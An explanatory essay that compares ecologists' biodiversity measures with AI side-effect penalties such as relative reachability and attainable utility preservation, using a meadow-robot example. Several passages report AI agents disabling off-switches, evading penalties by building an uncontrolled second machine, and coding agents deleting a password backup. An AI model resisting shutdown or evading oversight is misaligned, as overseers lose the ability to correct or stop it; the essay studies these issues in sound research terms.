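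Ecologists have also argued about why diverse plots do better. One explanation is complementarity: species use different resources, as when deep and shallow roots draw water from different layers of soil. Another is the selection effect: a plot with more species is more likely to include an unusually productive one. Tilman and colleagues drew most of their mixtures at random from a pool of 18 species. If one of the 18 were very productive, a plot with one species would have a 6% chance of containing it and a plot with 16 species an 89% chance. Average productivity would rise with diversity even if the other 17 species contributed nothing, and protecting the productive one would be enough to maintain productivity. Lepš and colleagues point out that measuring functional diversity instead of species number does not remove this problem.

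The number of species matters more in longer experiments. In *Impacts of biodiversity loss escalate through time as redundancy fades*, Reich, Tilman and colleagues (2012) analysed two experiments that had each run for at least 13 years. Over time, diversity had a greater effect on plant growth, and that effect levelled off less at high species numbers. In remarks published by TABLE, a forum for debate about food systems, Reich said that earlier studies, most of them about two years long, had found no extra benefit beyond six or eight species. He said that over 14 years, all 16 species in the most diverse plots contributed increasingly.

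The Jena Experiment in Germany, which began in 2002, has 82 plots with one to 60 plant species from up to four functional groups, according to *Selection strengthens the relationship between plant diversity and the metabolic profile* (2025). Researchers sampled soil animals and microbes there over the first six years. *Plant Diversity Surpasses Plant Functional Groups and Plant Productivity* (2011) reports that, in the long term, plant diversity influenced soil life more than plant functional groups or productivity did. Groups as broad as "grasses" may leave out differences between plants that affect soil life.

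Measuring traits in more detail does not necessarily solve this. Van der Plas and colleagues measured 41 plant traits and 42 ecosystem properties in 78 experimental plots over ten years, and found that the traits predicted the properties poorly. *How to Improve the Predictions of Plant Functional Traits on Ecosystem Functioning?* replies that researchers must match each trait to the process it affects, as earlier studies did when they linked leaf nitrogen to productivity. This is reasonable, but a designer must first decide which processes matter. *Priority effects can be explained by competitive traits* (2025) cites the van der Plas study as evidence that traits predict an ecosystem's properties fairly well within a year but poorly across several years.

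Recent work outside experimental plots still tends to favour functional diversity over species diversity, though not by much. In alpine meadows and steppes on the Qinghai–Tibet Plateau, functional diversity explained 65% of the variation in a combined score for several functions, while species diversity explained 57%, according to *Diversity, functionality, and stability* (2025). *Global grassland productivity and carbon storage benefit from functional diversity* (Wirth, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports a favourable result worldwide, using a computer model of vegetation. Such a model assumes links between traits and growth, so it is better for showing what those links imply than for testing them.

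### Whether the experiments are too simple

Critics have objected that most of these experiments used few species, ran for only a few years and varied only the plants, not the animals and microbes that interact with them. Researchers also assembled many of the communities at random, whereas in nature some species are far more likely than others to disappear. Results from weeded plots might therefore be poor predictors of what happens when a real meadow loses species.

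In 2009 the marine ecologist Emmett Duffy replied that simple experiments probably understate the importance of diversity. Differences between species have little chance to matter in a uniform plot, or in a short experiment with no drought or disease outbreak. Reich's long-term results support his point about duration. Duffy and colleagues followed up in 2017 with a study of wild ecosystems, quoted in Bio4Climate's *Biodiversity effects in the wild are common*. Once the researchers allowed for other influences, the link between diversity and productivity was stronger there than in controlled experiments, and about as strong as the links with climate and nutrients. However, nobody had manipulated diversity in those places, so some unmeasured advantage of the more diverse sites could explain part of the link.

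There is also some evidence on the missing animals and microbes. *Aridity may alter the contributions of plants and fungi to grassland functions* (2024) describes a glasshouse study in which Martins and colleagues varied the plants and soil microbes in pots, then exposed the pots to drought. Richness across several kinds of organism was associated with higher levels of more functions than richness within any one kind, but all the measures together explained little of the variation.

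The objection that researchers treat productivity as good would remain even if experiments were more realistic. A farmer who wants hay may agree with them, but someone who wants orchids may prefer thin, unproductive grassland. Fertiliser can also raise productivity while driving out species. Díaz and Cabido, who promote functional diversity as much as anyone, say that conserving species richness still deserves the highest priority, for philosophical, cultural and practical reasons. They regard keeping ecosystems working as only one aim of conservation.

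### Rivets and spare parts

In their 1981 book *Extinction*, Paul and Anne Ehrlich compared species to the rivets in an aeroplane's wing. A plane can fly without a few of them, but each missing rivet weakens the wing, and nobody knows how many it can lose before it fails. The rival argument, associated with the ecologist Brian Walker, is based on redundancy, which means that several species fill the same role. An ecosystem can lose some of these species and still work much as before, so conservationists with little money should look first at the roles that only one or two species fill.

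If redundancy is common, an ecosystem's performance should stay nearly level until the last species in a role disappears, whereas if species are more like rivets, performance or safety should decline from the first loss. The results of short experiments often suggest redundancy. For example, *Concurrent anthropogenic stressors affect plant–soil systems with different plant diversity levels* (2025) reports an experiment in which every community had three functional groups and only the number of species varied. Adding species had positive effects on some properties of the system and neutral or negative effects on others, and the paper gives redundancy within the groups as a possible explanation. But Reich and colleagues found that plots that seem to show redundancy after two years can stop doing so after 14.

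Even if redundancy is common, some species may have no substitute. Mouillot, Bellwood and colleagues (2013), in *Rare Species Support Vulnerable Functions in High-Diversity Ecosystems*, asked whether those species tend to be rare. They used records of 846 coral reef fishes, 2,979 alpine plants and 662 tropical trees, with six to 14 traits for each. They gave a species a high vulnerability score if the species most similar to it were few and scattered, or if even those were not very similar. They left out how common the species itself was, so rarity alone could not raise its score.

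Among the species in the most vulnerable category, 98% of the fishes, 89% of the alpine plants and 52% of the trees were rare, meaning they occurred in fewer than 5% as many places as the most widespread species. Most species in any ecosystem are rare, so Mouillot and colleagues compared their results with random shuffles of the data. In all three ecosystems, rare species appeared among the most vulnerable more often than chance would predict.

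One of the fishes was the batfish. On the Great Barrier Reef, it can control outbreaks of seaweed that common parrotfishes and rabbitfishes cannot, according to *An Inordinate Fondness of Rarity*, a summary of the research. The tree with the highest score, *Pouteria maxima*, is known from only three collections in French Guiana. Its thick bark may help it survive the fires that climate change is likely to make more frequent there.

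The results do not support treating every rare species as vital. Mouillot and colleagues say that most rare species probably have common, redundant roles. They also assume that a species with an unusual combination of traits has an unusual role, and van der Plas's results are a reason to be cautious about that assumption. But an agent that spares common things and discards rare ones would sometimes destroy the only thing of its kind. The coding agents that Qu and colleagues tested made this mistake with the password backup.

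### Species that are alike until something goes wrong

Díaz and Cabido distinguish what a species does to an ecosystem from how it responds to change. Two grasses may feed the same cattle and hold the same soil, but only one may survive a hard frost. A researcher who measures them in a mild year will call them redundant.

Field studies in several places have found such differences. Díaz and Cabido describe pairs of plants in British chalk and limestone grassland that used resources in very similar ways but differed widely in their tolerance of an extreme drought. In central Argentina, plants from the same group differed in frost tolerance. In an Australian savannah, plants with the same effects differed in their resistance to grazing, and the tolerant ones kept carbon, nitrogen and water cycling when grazing was heavy. *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental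 change* notes that rare species can also replace dominant ones after a disturbance.

Suppose a drought has a 30% chance of killing each of the meadow's three grasses, and that one grass's survival doesn't affect another's. The chance of losing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, compared with 30% if there were only one grass. But if all three respond to drought in exactly the same way, they all survive or all die, and the chance of losing them is 30% however many there are. Spare species protect a role only to the extent that they respond differently. Similarly, two backup copies of a file work equally well on one disk or in different buildings, but a single fire can destroy both if they are on the same disk.

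*Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* (Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in German grassland. The researchers used data from 150 field plots to work out how 96 plant species fared as farmers mowed, grazed and fertilised more heavily. Forty-seven species became more common, 39 became less common and ten showed no consistent trend. They then dug up turf from 39 of the plots, cut each piece into four and gave the quarters different amounts of mowing and fertiliser for two years. They used plant greenness as a proxy for productivity.

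Greenness changed less in communities whose species differed more in their responses. But those communities also lost more species without gaining replacements, because the plants that coped with the new conditions took over from those that did not. An agent penalised only for lost function would have incurred little penalty as those species disappeared. The experiment is a limited test of redundancy because Pitzer and colleagues measured the variety of responses across all the species in a community, not among species with the same role, and because two years is short compared with Reich's work.

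### The two lost grasses

The North route through the meadow destroys two of the three grasses but leaves all four roles filled. That loss is harmless according to the redundancy argument but makes the meadow less safe according to the rivet argument. The robot can use the calculation above to compare how much each route raises the chance of losing a role, assuming each plant and insect species has an independent 30% chance of dying out in a bad year.

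| Route | Species left in the affected role | Chance of losing the role, before | Chance, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 of 3 grasses | 2.7% | 30% | 27.3 points |
| South | 0 of 1 nitrogen fixer | 30% | 100% | 70 points |
| East | 1 of 2 pollinators | 9% | 30% | 21 points |
| West | 1 of 2 other wildflowers | 9% | 30% | 21 points |

This penalty is better than a count of lost roles because it counts some damage on every route. South is still the worst, and North is now second. But East and West tie for best, even though West would wipe out the orchid worldwide, because the common daisy fills the same role as the orchid.

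The calculation also leaves out which grass survives. In the fields that Pitzer and colleagues studied, perennial ryegrass gained the most as land use intensified and quaking grass declined the most. If the meadow's three grasses include both of these and the robot leaves only quaking grass, the role is at risk as soon as the farmer starts to fertilise. If it leaves only ryegrass, the role may be at risk if the farmer stops. Both versions of North leave six species and four roles, so the robot needs to forecast what the farmer will do to choose between them. Keeping all three grasses makes that forecast less important, which is part of what economists mean by option value.

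### Introduced species as replacements

If only roles matter, it shouldn't matter where the species that fill them come from. On islands off Mauritius, conservationists acted on this idea by releasing giant tortoises from Aldabra, another island in the Indian Ocean, to graze and spread seeds as the extinct native tortoises did.

Ecologists disagree about how far to take the principle. In 2011 Mark Davis and 18 other ecologists argued in *Nature* that conservationists should judge species by their effects, not their origins. More than a hundred scientists signed a letter objecting that the article understated the harm from introduced species, some of which do little damage for decades before they spread.

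Part of the disagreement is about prediction. Díaz and Cabido describe how the nitrogen-fixing tree *Myrica faya* invaded forests in Hawaii and changed their structure and functioning, and how introduced grasses have made fires more frequent on several continents. These invaders added roles, so a count of roles would have recorded a gain. A replacement for a lost native instead fills a role that existed before, but it may also bring traits that the native never had. The tortoises are a relatively safe case because people can count them, fence them in and remove them if something goes wrong, which is harder to do with a plant whose seeds blow across a valley.

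The rest of the disagreement is about value. Suppose the robot takes the South route, destroys the clover and sows garden lupins, which also fix nitrogen. The meadow again has eight species and four roles. If the lupins grow tall and shade out the daisies, the designer can add height to the list of traits, and the penalty will rise. But the farmer may object simply because clover, unlike lupins, belongs in that meadow, and no measure of what the plants do will reflect that objection.

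## Counting reachable states or attainable goals

A designer who wants to protect species or roles first has to name them. Several AI researchers have tried to avoid this by measuring what an agent could still do after acting. A robot that has broken a vase can no longer put flowers in it or carry it to another room. Penalizing the robot for every possibility it eliminates therefore discourages it from breaking the vase, even if the designer never listed vases as something to protect.

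Counting reachable states or attainable goals works in small tests. But someone has to decide what counts as one possibility, and that decision affects the count about as much as an ecologist's choice of traits affects a diversity measure.

### The general formula

Krakovna and colleagues put the main proposals into a single form, which they call a value-difference measure:

d = Σ w_x f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(actual))

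Each x is one of the things being counted, such as a state of the world or a goal. V_x is how well the agent could attain x, w_x is the weight of x, and f turns the change in V_x into a penalty. The designer can choose an f that ignores increases in V_x, or one that penalises increases as much as decreases.

The designer therefore has to supply a list of things that count, a weight for each and a rule for how to treat gains. Krakovna and colleagues wrote the formula for AI agents, but it can be extended to species richness by setting V_x to 1 when species x is present and 0 when it is absent.

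| Measure | What is on the list | Weights | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in species richness | each species | equal | cancel losses |
| Relative reachability | each possible state of the world | equal | ignored |
| Attainable utility preservation | each goal the designer supplies | equal | penalised like losses |

Neither of the AI measures lets gains cancel losses, so the robot could not make up for two lost grasses by sowing two weeds. The effect of their equal weights depends on how finely the list divides the world, so the weights are not neutral.

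### Relative reachability and the box test

The reachability of state b from state a, written R(a; b), is γ^n if the agent needs n steps to get from a to b, and 0 if it can never get there. The designer picks γ, which is at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has an R of about 0.90. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is 1 for any state the agent can be sure of reaching eventually. If the outcome of an action is partly random, R is the expected value of γ^n under the best plan.

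Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all N possible states:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

An older and simpler measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(actual; baseline). It depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. If the agent breaks one vase, it can never get back, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 and stays there even if the agent breaks another ninety-nine.

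Krakovna and colleagues compared the two measures in a small grid world called Box. A box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses a point with each move. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back. But pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it, so neither path allows a return to the exact starting state.

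The unreachability penalty was therefore at its maximum on both paths, so the agent took the short one, as it did with no penalty. With relative reachability it took the longer path, because the short one pushes the box into a corner and rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else. Relative reachability succeeded and unreachability failed with all three baselines tested.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) arrived at nearly the same measure from a different starting point. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They therefore reward the agent for how well it could carry out a randomly chosen future task, where each task is to reach one particular state.

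On its own, this reward would encourage the agent to stop other people from using things up, for example by taking food away from someone about to eat it. To prevent that, the method adds a hypothetical second agent that starts from the baseline, and it gives the reward only when both agents have reached the target. If the real agent needs n steps and the hypothetical one needs m, the reward is the smaller of γ^n and γ^m. In a deterministic environment, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

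Relative reachability can therefore be read as a forecast that every possible state is equally likely to be requested next. This is unrealistic for a farmer, who is far more likely to ask for hay than for a meadow without grass. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the likely tasks from human feedback. This seems sensible, but the designer would then need some of the information about people's wishes that the method was meant to do without.

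The future-tasks agent avoided the corner in Box. In a harder puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an agent rewarded only for reversibility left both boxes stuck, because it had already lost the whole reward by collecting a coin, which is irreversible. The future-tasks agent left neither stuck. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to approximate it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the future-tasks reward.

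Relative reachability also detects when one reachable state has been swapped for another. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, where one is broken in the agent's current state and the other is broken in the baseline. The agent can reach two of the four possible states from either starting point, so a count of reachable states would show no change. But it can't reach the baseline from its current state, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4. The Jaccard index similarly detects when one species replaces another, which leaves species richness unchanged.

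### Each further loss costs less

Averaging over states has a less welcome consequence, which follows from the definition but is an inference here, not a published finding. Suppose a room contains n separate items, each intact or destroyed, and the agent can destroy any of them but repair none. The room has 2^n possible states, and at first the agent can reach them all. Once it has destroyed k items, it can reach only the 2^(n−k) states in which those k are destroyed. With γ = 1, the penalty is the share of states it has lost:

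d = 1 − 2^(−k)

The penalty is 0.5 for losing the first item, 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the third. The formula matches Krakovna and colleagues' example, where the penalty for breaking one of two intact vases is 1/2.

This could change what an agent does. Suppose β is 10, so that a robot normally incurs a 5-point penalty for breaking a vase, and that it would gain 1 point by taking a shortcut that breaks the vase. The robot goes around it. Now suppose its task is to make an omelette, and it has already broken three eggs. Breaking the eggs raised d to 0.875, and breaking the vase would raise it only to 0.9375, adding a penalty of about 0.6 points. The robot now takes the shortcut, because the damage its task required has reduced the penalty for avoidable damage.

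The redundancy argument from ecology supports the opposite conclusion. If each grass has the same 30% drought risk as before, each grass lost increases the risk to the role by more than the previous loss did.

| Grass destroyed | Added relative reachability penalty | Added chance of losing all grass in a drought |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 6.3 points |
| Second | 0.25 | 21 points |
| Third | 0.125 | 70 points |

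If the robot can't restore anything, relative reachability ranks the routes across the whole meadow much as species richness does. North gets a penalty of 0.75 for losing two grasses, and each of the other routes gets 0.5 for losing one species. If the robot can buy seed and bumblebees to replace everything except the orchid, and γ = 1, the penalty for North, South and East falls to zero because the robot could still restore the meadow. The penalty for West stays at 0.5. Counts of species, roles or crop pollination in the meadow do not distinguish repairable losses from irreparable ones.

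### Dividing the world into units

The list of states also depends on how the designer describes each item. Suppose a vase can stand on any of nine shelves or lie broken on the floor, which gives it ten conditions. A robot that breaks the vase can then reach only one of the ten, so the penalty is 0.9. If the designer describes the orchid only as alive or dead, the penalty for killing it is 0.5. In general, the penalty for destroying an item with m intact conditions, all within the robot's reach, is m/(m + 1). Other independent items don't affect this penalty, because they multiply the number of states equally before and after the loss.

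This is again an inference from the definition. Destroying the vase counts as a greater loss than destroying the last orchid of its kind only because the designer recorded where the vase stands, not because anyone decided that the vase matters more. If the designer also recorded which of nine spots the orchid grows in, and the robot could transplant it, the two losses would count equally.

Conservation agencies face this problem when taxonomists split one species into two. Many biologists now treat African elephants as two species, one of the forest and one of the savannah. If every African elephant died, one species would be lost under the old classification and two under the new one, though the same animals would be dead. The relative reachability penalty would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 with the split.

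In a proposal they call "twenty billion questions", Armstrong and Levinstein consider how coarsely to describe the world. At the finest level of detail, every world that contains the AI differs from every world that doesn't. They therefore use billions of variables to divide the possible worlds into cells, and treat worlds in the same cell as equivalent. Naiff and Goel give the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples of these variables. Nobody has to measure them all precisely, because the AI estimates how its actions would affect them.

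Armstrong and Levinstein expect that adding variables will quickly make it harder for an AI to find a drastic plan that leaves all of them undisturbed. That seems right for the danger they have in mind, an AI that changes the whole world, but it offers less protection to a single orchid species. If the orchid is one of twenty billion variables and the designer averages over them, its extinction hardly changes the average. Naiff and Goel describe a version that uses the largest change in any variable, which could detect the extinction. But the designer would then have to decide how big a change in Dhaka's air pressure is equivalent to the loss of an orchid species.

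In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues suggest another way to handle large worlds, by giving the agent partial credit for reaching states similar to the target. Someone then has to define similarity, as ecologists do for Rao's Q. If similarity depends on plant cover, a meadow with the orchid and one without it are almost identical.

### From states to goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which replaces the list of states with a list of goals. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, and the agent learns how well it could do at each. Its penalty for an action is

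λ · Σ |Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)| / Σ Q_i(doing nothing)

Q_i is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took the action and then pursued goal i as well as it could. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty independent of the units of reward, and λ has the same role as β.

Turner and colleagues regard comparing states as an indirect way to measure what matters. Designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later, so the agent must still be able to do the right thing after the correction. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes it harder to produce every kind of widget the machine could make. A robot that paces the factory floor also changes the state of the world, but it hardly affects what anyone can do next. Goals are also more practical to work with, because relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states (a million for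 a world with 1,000 states), while attainable utility preservation needs only one learned function per goal.

The argument is persuasive about the pacing robot, but the designer still has to write the list of goals. Suppose the meadow robot's list has four: fodder for cattle, a plant that fixes nitrogen, a pollinated crop and a living orchid. Each is either attainable or not, the robot can't restore anything, and the penalty is the share of goals lost. Another designer writes eight goals, each of which is to have a particular species in the meadow.

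| Route | Penalty with four goals | Penalty with eight goals |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0.25 (worst) |
| South | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| East | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| West | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With four goals on the list, the North route incurs no penalty, because the one remaining grass still feeds the cattle, but with eight goals it is the worst route. The four-goal robot could also destroy the daisy and the hoverfly without penalty, since no listed goal depends on them. The result depends on which goals are listed, just as functional diversity depends on which traits are chosen. Counting goals does avoid one problem, though, because when each goal depends on a single species, losing two species is penalized twice as much as losing one.

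### Random goals and the off-switch

Turner and colleagues' most surprising result is that the goals may not need to be well chosen. In a test like Box, giving an agent five random reward functions was enough to keep it from pushing a crate into the corner. They conclude that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so preserving a few arbitrary abilities often preserves the one the designer wanted.

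If that held everywhere, a designer would hardly need a list. But a random goal assigns scores to states, so it still depends on how the designer describes those states. Suppose each goal gives every state an independent random score between 0 and 1, and a patient agent can go to the best reachable state and stay there. With N reachable states, the expected best score is N/(N + 1).

The meadow's eight species give 256 states. If the robot wipes out one species for good, 128 remain, but the expected best score falls only from 0.996 to 0.992, because almost every goal has another state that would do nearly as well. Losing the last surviving species would lower the score much more, from 0.67 to 0.5. This simplified calculation suggests that in a richly described world, random goals protect any one species only weakly until most of the others are gone. A larger λ would strengthen the protection,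 but the orchid and the daisy would still be protected equally.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses, to discourage it from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down will soon be unable to achieve anything. If it disables the switch, its abilities increase compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

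The team tested this and four other situations in small grid worlds. Attainable utility preservation gave the best outcome in all five when the agent had a model of its world and could look several steps ahead. Relative reachability did so in three, failing the off-switch test and one that depended on the baseline. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the baseline and the treatment of gains. They expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if both are the same, so the results don't show that counting goals is better than counting states.

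Penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making improvements, as Krakovna and colleagues note. Conservationists would face the same trade-off. A penalty on added roles would have applied to the nitrogen-fixing tree that invaded Hawaii's forests, but it would also apply to the return of a native species that had been missing for a century.

### SafeLife and the attempt to scale up

The early tests used worlds with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* offered a much larger one. Its agent earns points for building patterns of live cells in marked places or for removing red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, and the test measures whether it leaves them alone. The side-effect score compares where green cells are after the agent has acted with where they would have been without it. Destroying a cell adds more to the score than moving it a short way.

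The first penalty tested in SafeLife applied to every cell that differed from its starting condition. It helped somewhat on levels where nothing changed unless the agent acted. In the building task, a moderate penalty reduced side effects from 35% to 21% of the possible maximum, but it also reduced task completion from 48% to 42%.

On levels where yellow cells sprouted at random, a penalty sometimes made results worse. In one removal task, it raised disturbance of the yellow patterns from 9% to 91%, because the agent destroyed new growth to bring the board closer to its starting state. When the agent only had to find the exit, a mild penalty cut its success rate from 64% to 3.4% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

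Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife, whose levels have billions of possible states. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to summarise each screen as one number. The researchers used a single goal, making that number as high as possible, without choosing what the number represented. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this goal, then learned its real task with a penalty for changing its ability to pursue it.

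| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward compared with the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | slightly higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, random growth | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

In the three tasks without random growth, the simple penalty on changed cells limited damage at least as well as Turner and colleagues' method, but the agent earned less reward. In the task with random growth, the agent with the simple penalty usually earned no reward. Turner and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to reversibility. Under their method, an agent can push a crate aside and put it back later with little penalty, whereas the simple method penalizes it for every changed cell.

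It is less clear why one meaningless goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so a measure based on almost any goal will detect the damage. But using four or eight goals gave poor results, although extra goals had helped in the small grid worlds, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also scored the agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels.

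These results are dated, because the agents were small neural networks that learned one game from scratch, unlike the language-model agents that deleted the password backup in Qu and colleagues' tests. The success with a single goal probably also depended on green patterns filling much of what the agent saw. A number that summarised a photograph of the meadow would mostly reflect the grass, and it might hardly change if the orchid died.

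### Whose abilities count

Both measures concern what the agent can do. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the future-tasks reward depends on the agent's own ability to complete those tasks, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* makes a similar point about relative reachability and attainable utility preservation. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability because they want people to remain able to correct the agent, but the abilities in their formula are still the agent's.

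The difference matters when the agent can do things that people can't. Suppose the meadow robot digs up every orchid and keeps the seeds in a store that only it can open. The robot could replant them at any time, so with γ = 1 relative reachability is zero, even though the farmer has lost the orchid. Removing a handrail may also leave a wheeled robot's options unchanged while making a staircase unusable for an elderly person.

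Naiff and Goel describe a further weakness, based on earlier work by Armstrong. An agent that is penalized for becoming more capable can build a second machine, outside its control, that becomes more capable instead. A penalty on lost abilities is harder to evade this way. But a very powerful agent has so many ways to achieve anything that it could do great damage and still keep all its own options open.

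Some researchers have tried to count other agents' abilities instead. Turner and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Bussmann and others that protects what a second agent could achieve. Other teams have trained AI assistants to increase a person's "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how much the person's actions affect what happens next.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on the goals a person could attain. A goal is any set of states a person might want, such as all those in which the orchid is alive next spring. The robot doesn't try to guess which goals people actually have. For each possible goal g, it estimates the probability V_g that the person would attain it, allowing for mistakes, habits and what other people are likely to do. The person's power, in bits, is

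W = log₂ Σ V_g²

Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The measure squares the probability of attaining each goal, which favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which makes four outcomes attainable with probability one half each, is worth 0 bits.

The logarithm stops repeated damage from counting for less. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a 2026 theory paper by the same two researchers, shows that this form follows from a set of requirements, including that a person's power over two unrelated matters should add up. If a person can keep or discard each of several items, each one the robot destroys reduces that person's power by one bit, however many it has already destroyed.

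Allowing for mistakes also means that more options aren't always better. In one worked case, a robot offers a menu to a person who sometimes picks the wrong item. The measure peaks at a moderate number of items, because a longer menu makes the person less likely to get what they want. Relative reachability has no such peak. It counts every reachable state, even if there are so many that nobody could find the one they wanted.

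The robot also has to combine its measures of different people's power. With Heitzig and Potham's recommended settings, if someone loses their last choice between two options, no increase in the power of one other person who already had such a choice can make up for it.

In a test of this idea, a locked door stood between a person and part of a small grid world. The robot was told only that the person might want to reach any open cell. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Relative reachability would give it no reason to do this, and attainable utility preservation might penalise it for opening the door.

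A robot that seeks to increase human power might change a great deal, since it isn't designed to limit its impact. The 2026 paper mentions that a designer could instead use the measure as a limit, letting the robot pursue some other task as long as human power doesn't fall, though the robot may find no plan that meets this condition. The measure also handles the off-switch differently from Turner's. In most versions of a simple case, the robot would disable a button that destroyed it, because the person would permanently lose its help, but it would usually leave a pause button working.

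Neither paper tests the measure with real people, and the problem of units remains. Heitzig and Potham avoid treating single states as goals, partly because a list of such goals would work poorly when the model of the world was refined. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that the level of detail and the choice of goals could both lead to convenient but inaccurate models.

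This problem is worse if the measure rewards gains. Suppose the farmer can keep or remove the orchid, a choice worth 1 bit, and the barn door comes in only one colour. The robot destroys the orchid and brings paint in nine colours, giving the farmer a choice worth about 3.2 bits. By this measure the farmer is 2.2 bits better off. To rule out this trade, the designer would have to know how much people care about orchids and about paint.

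## Ecosystem services and human preferences

A designer has to tell the robot something about what people want to stop it from trading the orchid for nine colours of paint. Conservation agencies account for people's needs by protecting ecosystem services such as crop pollination. Some AI researchers have tried to infer what people want from the state they keep their surroundings in, and others have built agents that ask them. These methods all rely on what people already use, look after or know about, so they work badly for anything people have not yet noticed they need.

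### From a bumblebee to a harvest

When a bumblebee carries pollen between flowers, it performs an ecosystem function. If the flowers belong to a crop, the function is also a service, because someone gains from it. The benefit is the gain itself, such as a larger harvest.

These links can break. A farmer who switches to wheat, which doesn't need insect pollination, ends the pollination service even if the bees are unharmed. In *The quest for a mechanistic understanding of biodiversity–ecosystem services relationships*, Duncan, Thompson and Pettorelli (2015) criticise researchers for often measuring a function and assuming that the services follow. Researchers commonly use plant growth as a proxy for services, yet the paper cites a study in which highly productive cropland had less pollination and pest control. Links between biodiversity and services also vary. In the UK, places with intermediate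 biodiversity store the most carbon, because physical conditions in the uplands strongly affect how carbon cycles there.

Kleijn, Winfree and colleagues (2015), in *Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument for wild pollinator conservation*, calculate the yearly benefit from one bee species, in dollars per hectare, as

V = P × Y × D × ρ

P is the crop's price per tonne, Y is the yield per hectare, D is the share of the yield that would disappear without pollination, and ρ is the species' share of all bee visits to the crop's flowers.

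Suppose the crop beside the meadow sells for $500 a tonne and yields 20 tonnes a hectare. If 40% of the harvest depends on bees and the bumblebee makes a quarter of the bee visits, the bumblebee is worth $1,000 a hectare. If the crop's price halves, so does the bumblebee's value, even though it carries as much pollen as before. The orchid has no value by this measure, whatever the crop's price.

### The argument for protecting services

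People who want conservation to focus on ecosystem services usually argue that humans depend on them, that economists can value them, and that protecting them will also protect biodiversity.

According to *An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic insecticides*, 87 major food crops depend on animal pollination, and they make up 35% of the world's crop production by volume. Many of these crops would still yield something without animal pollinators, so the share of food at risk is smaller than 35%.

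Economists can also put a value on pollination. In the 53 studies with enough data, Kleijn and colleagues found that wild bees contributed an average of $3,251 a hectare, about the same as managed honey bees. Such figures can persuade a farmer or a finance ministry, but they measure what people receive, not the condition of the insects that provide it. *Spatial and Temporal Trends of Global Pollination Benefit* notes this limit in its own global estimates and cites a British study in which honey bees could meet 70% of the demand for crop pollination in 1984 but only 34% in 2007. Wild pollinators had to make up the difference, and a calculation based on harvests alone would not have shown the change.

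In a 2006 article in *Nature*, the ecologist Douglas McCauley objected to basing conservation on market values. One example was a coffee farm in Costa Rica, where researchers had estimated that bees from nearby forest were worth about $60,000 a year. Coffee prices then fell, and the owners planted pineapple, which doesn't need the bees. The forest's pollination was then worth nothing to the farm, although the forest hadn't changed.

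The economist Robert Costanza replied that valuing a service doesn't mean selling it, and that many services are public goods, which markets handle badly. This is a good answer to the complaint about markets, but it doesn't solve the pineapple problem, because a public agency using the same formula would also have recorded a fall in value to zero.

### How many bees a farmer needs

The claim that protecting services protects biodiversity is the easiest to test. Kleijn and colleagues combined 90 studies of wild bees on 1,394 fields, covering 20 crops on five continents. Researchers in those studies recorded 73,649 bees of 785 species on crop flowers. Those species made up 12.6% of the bee species known from the states and countries studied.

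Most of the 785 species made only a small share of the visits to crops. Kleijn and colleagues called a species dominant if it made at least 5% of the visits in any one study. Only 2% of the known species were dominant, and they made almost 80% of all visits. In the four countries with official lists of threatened bees, 44% of bee species were threatened on average, but these species made up only 0.3% of the individual bees on crops.

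The dominant bees are also easy to help. Measures such as planting wildflowers or leaving strips of grass beside fields roughly tripled their numbers. These measures are unlikely to help threatened species, which often no longer live near intensively farmed land. A farmer could therefore secure most of today's pollination at little cost while rare bees continued to decline.

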